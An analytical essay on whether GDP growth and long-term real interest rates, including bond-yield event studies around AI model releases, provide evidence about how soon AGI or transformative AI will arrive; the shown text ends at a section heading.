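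Narayanan and Kapoor can point to figures of theirs, quoted in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, showing that 40% of American adults were using generative AI in August 2024 but that it was involved in only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects of AI may be gradual at first but denies that this makes AI a normal technology. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* goes further and predicts that within two to ten years AI will improve itself until Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about what it can't do no longer matter.

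The two camps disagree surprisingly little about the near term. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor and three of the people behind *AI 2027* agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that it would spread through the economy fairly gradually until then. They defined strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work autonomously at least as well as top humans, which is a stricter standard than matching skilled workers. The *AI 2027* group added that AI might stop being normal somewhat before strong AGI.

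All of them also thought that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029 and that the world would probably still look much the same early that year. The AI Futures Project has since moved its dates much earlier, but this did not require it to change its expectations for national output.

The four views differ less about the next few years than about the observations that would embarrass them:

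| View | Before AGI or the point of no return | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | World growth far above 3%, very probably at least 10% in some year | AGI exists while world growth is still about 3% |
| Kokotajlo | Growth probably ordinary, but either order possible | Years of AI-driven growth above 10% before any point of no return |
| Yudkowsky | Growth near its usual rate until the end | Growth of 10% in a year, clearly caused by AI |
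| Narayanan and Kapoor | Gradual gains over decades | Strong AGI developed and deployed by about 2035 |

Only Christiano's view implies that today's growth should look different if AGI is very close. How much ordinary growth should change a forecast therefore depends on whether the forecaster thinks growth must rise before AGI arrives. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of AGI within two years at 30%. They might also give ordinary growth today a 98% chance if AGI is further away or can arrive before growth rises, but only a 5% chance if AGI is within two years and growth must rise first. If they are certain that growth must rise first, they should lower their 30% to about 2%. If they consider the two orders equally likely, they should lower it to about 18%, and if they are certain that AGI can arrive first, they should leave it at 30%. Forecasters who disagree about what the growth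 figures mean disagree almost entirely about this order, which they cannot determine from the figures.

### Slow reorganisation and the productivity J-curve

A powerful technology might not show in the statistics for a while, for several reasons. One is slow adoption, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Companies opened electric power stations in New York and London in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. They took about two more decades to reach half, and the surge in manufacturing productivity came in the 1920s.

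The delay came largely from the layout of factories. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts connected each machine to a shaft. Many early adopters replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but changed little else. The larger gains came when engineers gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order that materials moved through the factory, use lighter buildings and stop one machine without stopping the rest. Most owners did not want to rebuild a factory that still worked, so they often waited until they needed a new one.

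Firms that give every employee a chatbot but change nothing else may be like factories that used an electric motor to turn the old shafts. The forty-year delay David describes is good evidence that weak AI may take a long time to affect output. It is much weaker evidence about how long AGI would take. AI reaches most offices over an internet connection they already have. More importantly, an AI that could learn a job as well as a person could fit into the existing organisation as a new employee does, and could help to redesign it.

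Reorganisation can also lower measured productivity before raising it, as *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) explains. A firm that redesigns its procedures or retrains its staff is investing, but national accounts mostly do not count the result as output. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit a year. If ten of them spend a year redesigning the work around AI, output falls to 90 and measured productivity falls by 10%. The next year all 100 work in production and the new design makes each of them 20% more productive, so output rises to 120 and measured productivity rises by a third.

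Both figures are misleading because they leave out an investment. In the first year the ten workers were producing something valuable, so the firm was not really less productive. Part of the second year's jump is a return on that work, which statisticians never counted among the firm's inputs. Plotted over time, measured productivity dips and then rises, roughly in the shape of a J. Brynjolfsson and his coauthors estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% higher than the official figure after correcting for the unmeasured investment that accompanied computer hardware and software.

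That correction is large, but it had built up over decades. The J-curve can hide only a limited amount of fast growth, because unmeasured investment lowers measured growth only when it increases. One extra percentage point of growth stays hidden this year if firms put an additional 1% of output into uncounted work, and hiding it again next year takes another 1% on top of that. Hiding ten points a year for three years would take about 30% of the economy. The J-curve could easily hide the first stages of a gradual run-up, such as the half-point changes that already take years to detect, but it could not hide transformative AI for long.

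### Bottlenecks

Output may also rise slowly because AI can do only some of the work. Suppose each unit of output requires one hour of task A and one hour of task B, and neither can replace the other. With 100 hours of labour, people spend 50 on each task and make 50 units. If AI takes over all of task A at no cost, people can spend all 100 hours on task B and make 100 units. AI has taken over half the labour, and output has doubled. Making the AI a thousand times faster at task A would add nothing, because people would still have only 100 hours for task B.

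If tasks must be done in fixed proportions and AI takes over a fraction f of the labour, output can rise to at most 1 ÷ (1 − f) times its old level. That limit is ten times the old level when f is 90% and a hundred times when f is 99%. Output may rise less if displaced workers lack the skills for the remaining tasks, or if buildings or materials run short. But people rarely need tasks in exactly fixed proportions, and output can exceed the limit if they can use more of what AI does well in place of what it does badly.

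The speed of automation matters as much as its extent. If AI takes over half of all labour across twenty years, output grows by at most an extra 3.5% a year. If it takes five years, the extra growth could be about 15% a year. If AI takes over 10% of the original labour each year, the limit on extra growth rises from 11% in the first year to 25% in the sixth and 100% in the ninth, because the amount left for people keeps shrinking. In that case, Christiano's four-year doubling would come well before the one-year doubling. The order would reverse only if AI halved the work left to people in a single year before it had done so over any earlier four-year period.

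The *AI 2027* group and Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in *Asterisk* that bottlenecks will restrain AI before strong AGI. When AI automates one part of research, for example, another part limits the overall pace, so research speeds up but not dramatically. They also agreed that strong AGI would differ because, by definition, it would be better than people at switching to new tasks as old ones were automated. Bottlenecks therefore support the view that output will stay fairly ordinary and then rise abruptly, but only if AI acquires the last few abilities quickly. If it acquires them one by one over twenty years, output will rise visibly along the way.

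### Goods that GDP misses

Gross domestic product (GDP), the usual measure of national output, values goods at what people pay for them. Someone who would once have paid a lawyer $300 to write a letter may now get one from a free chatbot. The lawyer's fee disappears from GDP, and the chatbot's letter adds nothing because it was free. If the customer spends the $300 on something else, GDP stays level even though the customer also has the letter.

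Price indices can also obscure how far AI has advanced. If AI cuts prices by 90% for goods that make up half the cost of a basket, the basket costs 55% of what it did, and the same income buys about 1.8 times as much. If it cuts those prices by 99.99%, the same income buys about twice as much. The second cut is a vastly greater technical achievement, but it adds little to purchasing power because the goods that AI cannot make cheaper account for nearly all of the basket's remaining cost. Official indices update their weights, so the exact numbers would differ, but the weight of the cheaper goods would still shrink unless people bought much more of them.

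Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (*GDP-B: Accounting for the Value of New and Free Goods in the Digital Economy*, 2019) tried to measure what GDP misses by asking people to choose between keeping a free service and giving it up for money. They estimated that counting Facebook's benefits would have added 0.05 to 0.11 percentage points a year to American growth. At the top of that range, GDP would have to miss the equivalent of about ninety such services to understate annual growth by ten percentage points.

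Mismeasurement also mainly affects what households get for free. When a manufacturer uses free AI to make more cars, the cars still count toward GDP. So free chatbots could explain why a useful technology has barely changed measured GDP, but they don't explain flat output well if AI is supposed to be doing most of the work in factories and offices. Nordhaus also looked outside information technology for fast productivity growth that official figures had missed, and found none.

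### When an appeal to lags stops being testable

Any of these mechanisms can explain why statistics stay flat despite powerful AI, and they are easy to invoke after the fact. Blaming lags is untestable unless forecasters say how long the delay could last or what signs of progress should appear in the meantime. Without those details, forecasters who expect AGI soon can explain away every disappointing year. Those who expect it later can similarly dismiss every new capability until it shows up in GDP.

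However, each mechanism should produce its own observable effects. If slow reorganisation is delaying the gains, firms that have redesigned their work around AI should already be outperforming similar firms that haven't. If unmeasured investment is hiding them, companies should be moving a growing share of staff time into redesign and training. If bottlenecks are limiting output, workers should be moving into tasks that AI can't do, and the prices of what AI can do should be falling. If GDP doesn't capture the gains, people should demand a lot of money to give up the AI they use for free. If none of these effects appear, there is reason to doubt that the capability exists. The revenue of AI companies can also help test whether it does.

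A forecaster who states the expected delay between capable AI and faster growth can calculate how much to lower their confidence after years without an effect. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that existing AI is good enough to raise growth noticeably once firms have adapted. If it is good enough, the expected delay is three years, and the effect has the same chance of starting each month until it starts, there is a 19% chance of seeing no effect for five years. Five years without an effect should then reduce the 50% to about 16%. With an expected delay of twenty years, the chance of seeing no effect for five years is 78%, and the 50% should fall only to 44%. Either delay may be reasonable, but a forecaster who switches from three years to twenty after seeing no effect for five years has avoided the test.

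A suitable commitment for Christiano's side would name both a growth rate and a level of AI. In the 2021 debate, Christiano thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in some year before a catastrophe, though he admitted this might come too late to be helpful. Yudkowsky wanted to exclude a year of 10% growth that merely followed a pandemic slump. This was sensible, since world output grew by about 6% in 2021 after shrinking in 2020. Anyone who uses ordinary growth as evidence against AGI today should also accept that if AGI arrives while growth is still ordinary, they were wrong about the order of events and not merely unlucky about the date.

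Kokotajlo's and Yudkowsky's views are harder to test against national output, because both allow it to stay normal until very late. Christiano complained that Yudkowsky predicted extraordinary events at the end but ruled out little beforehand, and Yudkowsky could not collect on a bet that only the end of the world would settle. Forecasters who expect no early change in the statistics should therefore name another measure that must change first, such as the speed of research inside AI companies. If they name none, they can't be shown to be wrong, but they also deserve no credit when growth is ordinary, since nearly everyone else expected that too.

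Narayanan and Kapoor agreed in Asterisk that if somebody develops and deploys strong AGI within a decade, their view will have failed or stopped being useful. The word "deploys" leaves some room for dispute, because a company might have such a system but use it only internally. They could remove the ambiguity by saying in advance that this would also count against their view, since they argue that nobody can build strong AGI in a laboratory without long feedback from the real world.

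Narayanan and Kapoor have also offered earlier tests. According to *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Narayanan would reconsider his view if a general-purpose assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. People could argue for years about whether an assistant "works", and benchmarks may not settle the question because they tend to use tasks that a computer can grade. Narayanan and Kapoor now help lead CRUX, a project that gives AI systems long, messy real-world tasks and studies a few attempts in detail. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) introduces the project.

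The *AI 2027* group, on the other side of the debate, has made a comparable commitment. In 2025 its members would not have been surprised if AI still sometimes failed to book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029, but they thought developers would probably fix such failures within ten years. If AI still could not book flights as reliably as a travel agent in late 2035, that would count against them, regardless of GDP.

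## What long-term real interest rates imply

National output may not grow unusually fast until AGI has arrived. Long-term interest rates could move earlier, because they depend on what people expect over the whole life of a loan. If investors expected AI to make them vastly richer by the 2040s, the rate on a thirty-year loan should be high today, whether the extra growth came before AGI or after it. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that rates were far too low for investors to be expecting such gains. They developed the argument later that year in the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*.

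Real interest rates are interest rates after expected inflation. The US government sells inflation-protected bonds (TIPS), whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields measure real rates fairly directly. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded on 31 March, Halperin gave the thirty-year real rate as 2.75%. That was the highest in 20 or 25 years, but he considered it within the normal range and nothing like what he would expect if markets shared the beliefs of people in San Francisco about AI.

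### Why expecting to be rich or dead raises interest rates

People have little reason to save this year if they expect a much higher income next year or expect to die before then. When people save less, borrowers compete for a smaller supply of savings, and the interest rate rises.

Suppose someone is deciding whether to lend a dollar for a year. If they expect to consume 30% more next year, an extra dollar then may be worth only 1 ÷ 1.3, or 77%, as much to them as a dollar now. They would therefore want 30% interest, and slightly more if they are impatient. If they instead expect the same income next year but a 50% chance that everyone will be dead, they would want 100% interest, because they have only half a chance of being alive to spend the repayment.

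Economists combine these motives in one formula:

r = ρ + p + γμ − ½γ²σ²

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is impatience, p is the yearly risk of extinction, μ is the average log growth of consumption and σ² is the variance of that growth. γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. When γ is 1, doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them. The last term is negative because people who are unsure about the future save more as a precaution. Chow and colleagues use the same formula but include the risk of death in ρ.

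With impatience of 1%, γ of 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk or uncertainty, the real rate is 3%. If growth rises to 30% a year, which is about 26% in logarithms, the real rate rises to 27% with continuous compounding, or 31% with annual compounding.

Expecting either a good or a bad outcome from AI raises the rate, so we can interpret a rise without knowing which one investors expect. This is an advantage over share prices, since extinction would make shares worthless. In the 2023 post, Chow and colleagues modelled a thirty-year rate under one forecast of transformative AI. The rate was 5.8% if the AI was certain to be safe and 6.3% if it was certain to kill everyone.

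The evidence that people save less when they expect shorter lives comes mostly from studies of individuals. Chow and colleagues cite a study from Malawi in which people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. In another study, people who learned earlier that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These results support the mechanism, but a person who is going to die is in a different position from a whole society that might die out. Someone who thinks extinction is probable might also keep saving in case it doesn't happen, since savings would matter only then.

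The closest historical parallel is the fear of nuclear war, but Chow and colleagues' post and paper conflict on how that fear relates to saving. In the post, they describe a few papers in which people who perceived a higher risk of nuclear war saved less. In the paper, they describe a 1990 survey of 431 Americans, and American saving rates over the Cold War, as showing that a higher perceived risk went with more saving. They cite only a comparison of 19 countries as pointing the other way. The extinction half of the argument therefore rests mainly on theory.

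### Whether real rates have followed expected growth

More data supports the growth half of the argument. Chow and colleagues plotted real rates on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada against later growth, and found that higher rates tended to be followed by faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. They used long-term rates because the relationship can reverse over a year or two, when a central bank raises rates and slows the economy.

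They also compared rates with professional forecasters' growth expectations, using surveys from 89 countries. Among countries with inflation-linked bonds, one extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about 0.6 points higher. In their regressions on changes, which they trusted more than those on levels, a one-point rise in expected growth went with an average rise of 0.53 points in the real rate. If that relationship held far outside the data, an increase in growth from 2% to 30% would raise real rates by about 15 points. That is roughly half the rise the formula gives when γ is 1, but it would still be easy to detect.

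Expected growth explained only 21–27% of the variation in the level of real rates on inflation-linked bonds, and 10% or less of the variation in their changes. In the larger sample, where Chow and colleagues subtracted inflation forecasts from ordinary bond yields, expected growth explained about 1% of the variation in levels. So real rates mostly move for other reasons.

The correlation might also have other explanations. Both growth and real rates used to be higher in rich countries, so the many observations may reflect little more than two downward trends. Or new inventions may lead firms to borrow and invest, which would raise interest rates first and growth later even if households ignored the future. A test using patent announcements was meant to settle whether expected growth raises rates, but it was still unfinished in the November 2023 version of the paper.

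The argument is still of some use for AI. If investors were sure of 30% growth, the effect on real interest rates would be large enough to see even if growth and rates are only loosely related. The loose relationship is a much bigger problem if investors only think such growth is possible.

### How large a chance of transformative AI the yield allows

For example, a bond might pay an inflation-adjusted $1,000 after thirty years and nothing before then. In this example, impatience is 1% a year, γ is 1 and there is no extinction risk. Without transformative AI, consumption grows at a continuously compounded 2% a year, so people end up 1.8 times as rich and the bond is worth $407 today. If growth jumps to 26% after ten years, people end up 221 times as rich, and the bond is worth only $3.35 today because an extra $1,000 would matter very little to them.

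If investors are unsure which will happen, the bond's price is the average of the two values, weighted by their chances. The yield follows from the price:

| Chance that growth jumps after ten years | Price of the bond today | Thirty-year real yield |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $407 | 3.0% |
| 10% | $366 | 3.35% |
| 50% | $205 | 5.3% |
| 90% | $44 | 10.4% |
| 100% | $3.35 | 19.0% |

A 10% chance of the jump cannot lower the bond's price by more than 10%, because in the other 90% of cases the bond is worth as much as before. A 10% fall in price adds only about a third of a percentage point to a thirty-year bond's annual yield. Most of the increase in yield comes when investors go from thinking the jump is likely to being certain of it.

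The formula above gives the wrong yields here because it assumes that possible growth rates follow a bell curve, whereas this scenario has two very different futures and almost nothing in between. Using the average and variance of growth for a 10% chance of the jump, the formula gives a yield of 1.1%, which is lower than the yield without AI.

A simple approximation works better. If q is the chance of a transformation early enough to make people many times richer within thirty years, then

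rise in the thirty-year yield ≈ −ln(1 − q) ÷ 30

Extinction has about the same effect, since a bond is worth nothing to people who are dead. The approximation also helps to explain the dramatic figures in the 2023 post. Chow and colleagues took several forecasts of transformative AI and calculated how far each should raise the thirty-year rate above the 2.8% that their model gave without AI. One forecast came from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra. The middle column below follows from the yearly chances they assumed:

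| Forecast | Chance within thirty years | Rise in the thirty-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 15% | 0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | 30% | 1.1 points |
| Cotra's, about 45% by 2043 | 63% | About 3 points |
| 50% by 2032, same yearly chance afterwards | 88% | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027, same yearly chance afterwards | 98% | 13.0 points |

The thirty-year yield mainly tests whether investors expect a transformation within about thirty years, and is a much weaker test of when they expect it. The 6.5-point rise in the fourth row comes mostly from the assumption that if AI has not arrived by 2032, it will very probably arrive by 2052. Someone who gives a 50% chance by 2032 but thinks it will otherwise take until after 2052, perhaps because current methods will have failed, should expect a rise of only about 2.3 points. This weakens Chow and colleagues' conclusion that markets were decisively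 rejecting timelines of less than ten years.

A yield of 2.75% is compatible with a market that ignores transformative AI and with one that takes it fairly seriously, because nobody knows what the yield would be without AI. If it would be 2.8%, as in the model, then investors are giving transformative AI no chance. If it would be 1.6%, the yield at the end of 2022, then AI accounts for 1.15 percentage points and the implied chance of transformative AI within thirty years is about 29%. Chow and colleagues knew that their model overestimated the level of real rates, so they sensibly relied on the differences between forecasts instead.

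In August 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave general AI about a 75% chance of arriving by the end of 2041. If investors agreed, and thought that such a system would soon bring 30% growth, the thirty-year yield should be more than four percentage points higher than it would be without AI. The yield is too low for investors to hold both views, so either they expect AGI later than Metaculus forecasters do, or they expect it to have a smaller effect on their consumption. The yield doesn't distinguish between these explanations, so it is primarily evidence about transformative AI. It is evidence about AGI only for someone who expects AGI to lead quickly to transformative AI.

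A smaller boom would be hard to detect in long-term interest rates. If growth rose from 2% to 5% after ten years, instead of to 26%, the thirty-year yield would rise by only two percentage points if investors were certain of the boom, and by less than one if they gave it a 50% chance. Halperin says in the Mercatus Center interview that 5% growth would be astounding but hard to infer from interest rates. He considers something like the late 1990s plausible for AI, and his argument is meant to rule out only explosive growth soon.

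The ten-year yield is a better test of an early economic transformation than the thirty-year yield, because shorter bonds are more sensitive to early dates. A 30% chance that growth jumps to 26% in five years would add 1.2 percentage points to the thirty-year yield but 2.4 to the ten-year yield, because the same loss of value is spread over fewer years. But the ten-year yield is a poor test of early AGI with a long delay. If AGI arrived in 2028 and companies then took ten years to build enough chips, power stations and robots, a ten-year bond bought today would mature before anyone was much richer.

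### Whether investors could profit from expecting AI

Low yields are evidence about AI only if investors are good at predicting it, or at least better than the people who disagree with them. Chow and colleagues think market efficiency is a reasonable starting point. In an efficient market, prices already reflect public information, so nobody can expect to profit by trading on it. If everyone could see that AGI was near and bond prices did not reflect this, investors could bet on rising rates, and their bets would push rates up.

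The potential profits are large. For each percentage point that rates rise, a bond's price falls by a percentage roughly equal to its duration, the average time in years until its payments. When Chow and colleagues wrote, privately held US Treasury bonds were worth about $17 trillion and had an average duration of about four years. A rise of three points would therefore reduce their value by about 12%, or $2 trillion. Slightly more than half of that fall would come from bonds with more than ten years to run, which is how Chow and colleagues arrived at a potential profit of $1 trillion for someone who expects only long-term rates to rise.

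They also give examples of market prices reflecting information that was not public. After the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded, investors seem to have identified the responsible company before investigators announced anything definitive. In 1954, lithium producers' shares rose by 461% after the announcement of the first hydrogen bomb tests, although nobody had said publicly that the bomb contained lithium. However, in both cases somebody already knew the relevant facts, and a few informed people could move the share price of a small company. Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, and the government bond market is far larger than the market for one small company's shares.

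The more serious difficulty is that an investor who is right about AGI might never benefit. Imagine a machine that pays $100 the day after transformative AI arrives. By then its owner is either dead or so rich that $100 hardly matters, so nobody would want to own it on the last day. Nobody would then want to buy it the day before, or on any earlier day, however sure they were of the payment. A bet on rising rates has the same problem if rates rise only when it is too late to spend the winnings.

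The bet pays off if other investors change their minds early enough. In the example above, somebody who sells the bond short at $366, when investors give the jump a 10% chance, can buy it back for $205 when they give it a 50% chance, and would then have years to spend the profit. Chow and colleagues reply similarly that a person who refuses the bet must believe both that AI will transform the world very suddenly and that investors will be slow to see it coming.

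This reply works well against forecasters who expect rapid revenue growth and faster research before AGI, because other investors would see these signs too. It does not work against Yudkowsky, who expects the world to look ordinary until near the end. On his view, the bet probably never pays, so a low yield is no evidence that he is wrong. Forecasters who expect no warning in output growth should also expect little warning from bonds.

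A person who expects AGI to make them rich or kill them can also borrow at today's rates and spend the money now, which does not depend on anyone else coming to share the forecast. Chow and colleagues suggest that philanthropists with short timelines could borrow to fund AI safety work. But even a billionaire would find it hard to spend enough to affect global interest rates, and tens of millions of ordinary savers might have to change their plans before yields moved much. On this view, the real interest rate reflects the expectations of ordinary savers more than the judgement of the best-informed investors.

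Investors who expect AGI can also make a more attractive bet than shorting bonds by buying shares in companies that make chips or AI. They may care most about futures in which property still matters, and in those futures the shares could return far more. If so, their opinions could affect share prices a lot and bond yields very little. Halperin himself points out that people in San Francisco are moving tens of billions of dollars on the belief that another industrial revolution is coming soon.

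How much a low yield should change a forecast therefore depends on how likely investors are to recognise that AGI is approaching and trade bonds accordingly. Consider a forecaster who gives AGI within five years a 30% chance and thinks yields would almost certainly be ordinary if it were further away. If the forecaster also thinks there is an 80% chance that yields would already be extraordinary if AGI were that near, seeing ordinary yields should lower the forecast from 30% to about 8%. If that chance is only 30%, the forecast should fall to about 23%. I find 23% more reasonable, because few savers appear to be thinking about AGI and yields can remain ordinary even when investors give it a sizeable chance.

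### How AI could lower interest rates

The formula treats society as one person who gets richer. But if AI enriched the owners of capital while most workers lost their wages, workers who saw this coming would want to save more, not less. The economist Caleb Maresca models such an economy in a 2026 paper (abstract in *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution). In the paper's baseline, AI that can automate most human labour raises growth from 2% to 11%, yet the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The extra return that shares offer over safe assets rises from 6% to more than 20%. Yields fall slightly at every maturity, even when firms adopt AI very quickly.

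A possible loss from AI can change the yield on the thirty-year bond described earlier more than an equally likely gain. Someone with a 10% chance of becoming 221 times as rich would pay $366 for the bond. Someone with a 10% chance of losing their job to AI and consuming half as much as today would pay $514, a yield of 2.2%, because an extra dollar in that future would be worth twice what it is worth now. The possible gain raises the yield by 0.35 points, while the possible loss lowers it by 0.8 points.

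Chow and colleagues accept that inequality would dampen the effect but reply that asset prices roughly reflect an average of investors weighted by wealth. Even if only a small elite expected to become very rich, its wish to spend early would still dominate that average. They also doubt that the whole economy could grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone.

Their own paper gives a reason to doubt the first reply. It reviews models in which people cannot borrow freely, and in those models the interest rate depends on whoever most wants to save. The future winners want to borrow against their coming wealth, while the worried workers want to lend. If the winners could borrow as much as they wanted, their demand would push the rate up. But a bank will not lend someone a hundred times their income on the strength of an expected singularity, so the worried workers have more influence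 on the rate. Their second reply is stronger for growth of 30% than for Maresca's 11%, because growth of 11% could leave many people behind for a long time.

Greater wealth may also fail to reduce the value of an extra dollar. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth can bring new goods as well as more of the existing ones. A person who could only buy more of today's food and furniture would soon have enough, but someone who could buy an extra decade of healthy life might want money in 2050 more than now. Chow and colleagues acknowledge that new goods can keep the value of an extra dollar high however much consumption grows, in which case the prospect of safe transformative AI would not raise real rates. The same is true if people care only about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. In both cases, expected extinction would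 still raise rates.

Treasury yields could also stay low for reasons specific to the bonds, even if people expect to be richer. If AI makes the economy grow faster, the government will collect more tax and find its debts easier to repay, so investors may accept a lower yield. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, note that Kung, Lustig and Paron propose a similar effect on ordinary Treasury bonds. It changes the premium that investors demand for holding long-term bonds and the price they pay for safety and convenience, but not the underlying real interest rate. The asset manager PIMCO, in *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, combines the improvement in public finances with precautionary saving and concludes that AI may lower rates over the medium term even as it raises long-run growth.

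The principal of TIPS rises and falls with consumer prices, but at maturity the government repays at least the original amount, which would matter if AI made almost everything cheaper. If prices halved over thirty years, an investor who lent $1,000 would still get $1,000 back, and it would buy twice as much. Investors who expected this would accept a quoted yield more than two percentage points lower. There is little sign that they do, since long-term inflation expectations have been stable, as Christensen and Rudebusch point out.

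### What else has raised real rates

AI can also raise rates without anybody expecting a transformation. A company that borrows to build a data centre needs to expect a good return, but not AGI, and its borrowing increases the demand for savings. According to Asia Business Daily's *Bond Market Sees AI Boom Differently from Warsh, "Driving Up Long-Term Rates"*, big technology companies had issued more than $300 billion of bonds for AI investment by May 2026. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated that the effect was similar to increasing the supply of long-term Treasury bonds by more than 10%. A Reuters columnist also links high borrowing costs to AI investment, which Goldman Sachs expects to total $7.6 trillion over five years.

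Maresca's earlier work gives a less familiar reason for high rates. As Blockworks describes it, the prospect of transformative AI could make people rush to acquire assets. If people's share of the work done by AI will depend on their wealth when it arrives, everyone has a reason to accumulate more than others before then. Capital then offers a claim on AI's future work as well as its ordinary return, so people will hold it even when that return is low, but loans must pay far more interest to compete. In the baseline, one-year rates reach 10–16%, compared with about 3% without this competition for wealth. Maresca explains in *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI* that people in this model save more and would eventually consume more even if the AI never came.

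The same economist has therefore found that expecting AI could raise rates sharply or push them nearly to zero, depending on the model. The models differ in who gets the gains and what people can do to secure a share, and nobody has data on either. This weakens the claim that every mainstream model predicts high rates, so ordinary rates are less evidence against AGI.

Central bankers also disagree about whether AI will raise or lower interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, expects AI to raise investment and reduce saving, and has slightly raised his estimate of the long-run real rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, who chairs the Federal Reserve, and Stephen Miran, a former governor, argue that AI lowers costs and inflation enough for the Fed to keep rates lower. Their argument could explain low short-term rates for some years. It is less clear why lower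 costs and inflation would hold down a thirty-year real yield, because prices and wages have time to adjust and monetary policy has little influence over that long a period.

Christensen and Rudebusch investigated why the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail after temporary disturbances pass, has risen recently. They estimated it daily from bond prices with four different models, removing the premium for holding long-term bonds and, in two of the models, the premium for bonds that are hard to sell. The estimated rate rose by an average of 1.16 percentage points from its low in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

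They then added up the changes in the natural rate within a day of important news. The rate rose by a total of 0.23 points, about a fifth of the increase, across 52 events that affected expected government deficits, such as budget votes and official cost estimates. Their list of events was generous, so the true contribution of deficit news may be smaller. The rate fell slightly around meetings of the Federal Reserve's policy committee and around AI model releases. Most of the rise remains unexplained, which they call a puzzle.

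The result is evidence only against the rise having come from AI news that arrived on particular days. Investors who gradually came to expect more from AI, through company results or through using it themselves, would have raised the rate on the days in between. Christensen and Rudebusch acknowledge this possibility, along with others unrelated to AI. Asian exporters and oil producers may be investing less of their savings in the West, the inflation after the pandemic may have made investors warier of government debt, and countries may need to borrow more for clean energy.

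Such forces can also work in the opposite direction and hide an effect of AI. Real rates fell for decades before the pandemic, a decline that Obstfeld (2023) surveys in *Natural and Neutral Real Interest Rates*. Christensen and Rudebusch list ageing populations, slower productivity growth and heavy saving in emerging economies (sometimes called a savings glut) among its causes. Professional forecasters' estimates of the natural rate fell by just over two points between 2007 and 2020. By the approximation above, a 45% chance of transformative AI would add about two points to a thirty-year yield. A savings glut could therefore hide the effect of a substantial minority chance, but not the sixteen points that certainty would add in the example.

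Real rates never exceeded 5% in the data Chow and colleagues used in 2023. If the thirty-year yield rose well above that while inflation stayed under control and the government had no trouble borrowing, few explanations would remain besides expectations of very fast growth or a serious fear of extinction. A rise from 2.75% to 3.5% would be much weaker evidence of either, since deficits, data-centre borrowing and shifts in foreign saving could each plausibly explain part of it.

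## How bond yields move when AI models are released

Economists who look at changes in long-term yields partly avoid needing to know what the level would be without AI. If investors care about AI progress, yields should move when new information about it arrives, whatever their starting level. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked for such moves around AI model releases. In the latest version (July 2026), which covers 30 release dates, they find that yields fell, although higher expected growth should have raised them.

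### How an event study works

An event study starts with a list of dates on which news arrived. Researchers measure how much a price or yield changed around each date and average the changes. They can learn little from a single event because other things happen in the same week, but the effects of unrelated news should roughly cancel out over many events.

Researchers also need to know how often chance would produce an average change that large. Suppose yields fell by an average of 0.1 percentage points around 30 releases. A computer can pick 30 random dates, calculate the average change around them, and repeat this thousands of times. If 2% of the random sets show a fall at least as large, researchers usually double this to 4%, because they would have counted a large rise as a response too. This 4% is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the releases made no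 difference.

### The releases and the tests

Andrews and Farboodi used major releases from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. They chose these companies because their models were most consistently near the top of Arena, a website where people vote between two models' answers. They measured yields on ordinary Treasury bonds and on TIPS from 30 trading days (about six weeks) before each release to 30 after, and also from 15 days before to 15 after. They started before the release because some outsiders get models early. METR, for example, got GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

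Sixteen of the 30 dates are in 2025, so the windows overlap heavily. The longer windows contain 1,830 trading days in total, but the whole period has only about 800, so the average day falls in more than two windows. To avoid counting the same movement repeatedly, Andrews and Farboodi used a regression that treats each day's change in yield as a sum of effects. If a day comes five days after one release and ten days before another, its change is the usual effect five days after a release, plus the usual effect ten days before one, plus noise. The regression finds the effects that best fit all the days, and adding them up gives the total change over the window. This assumes that every release has the same effect, which is unlikely for models as different as GPT-4 and Grok 1.5.

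Andrews and Farboodi checked the results in two ways. The permutation test compares the real release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates that have the same number in each year. It can mislead if companies rush out models in response to each other, because the real dates would then be more clustered than the random ones. The time-shift test preserves this clustering by keeping the real dates and shifting the yield data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days. It needs a lot of data from after each release, so they had to drop the last eight dates.

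### How much yields fell

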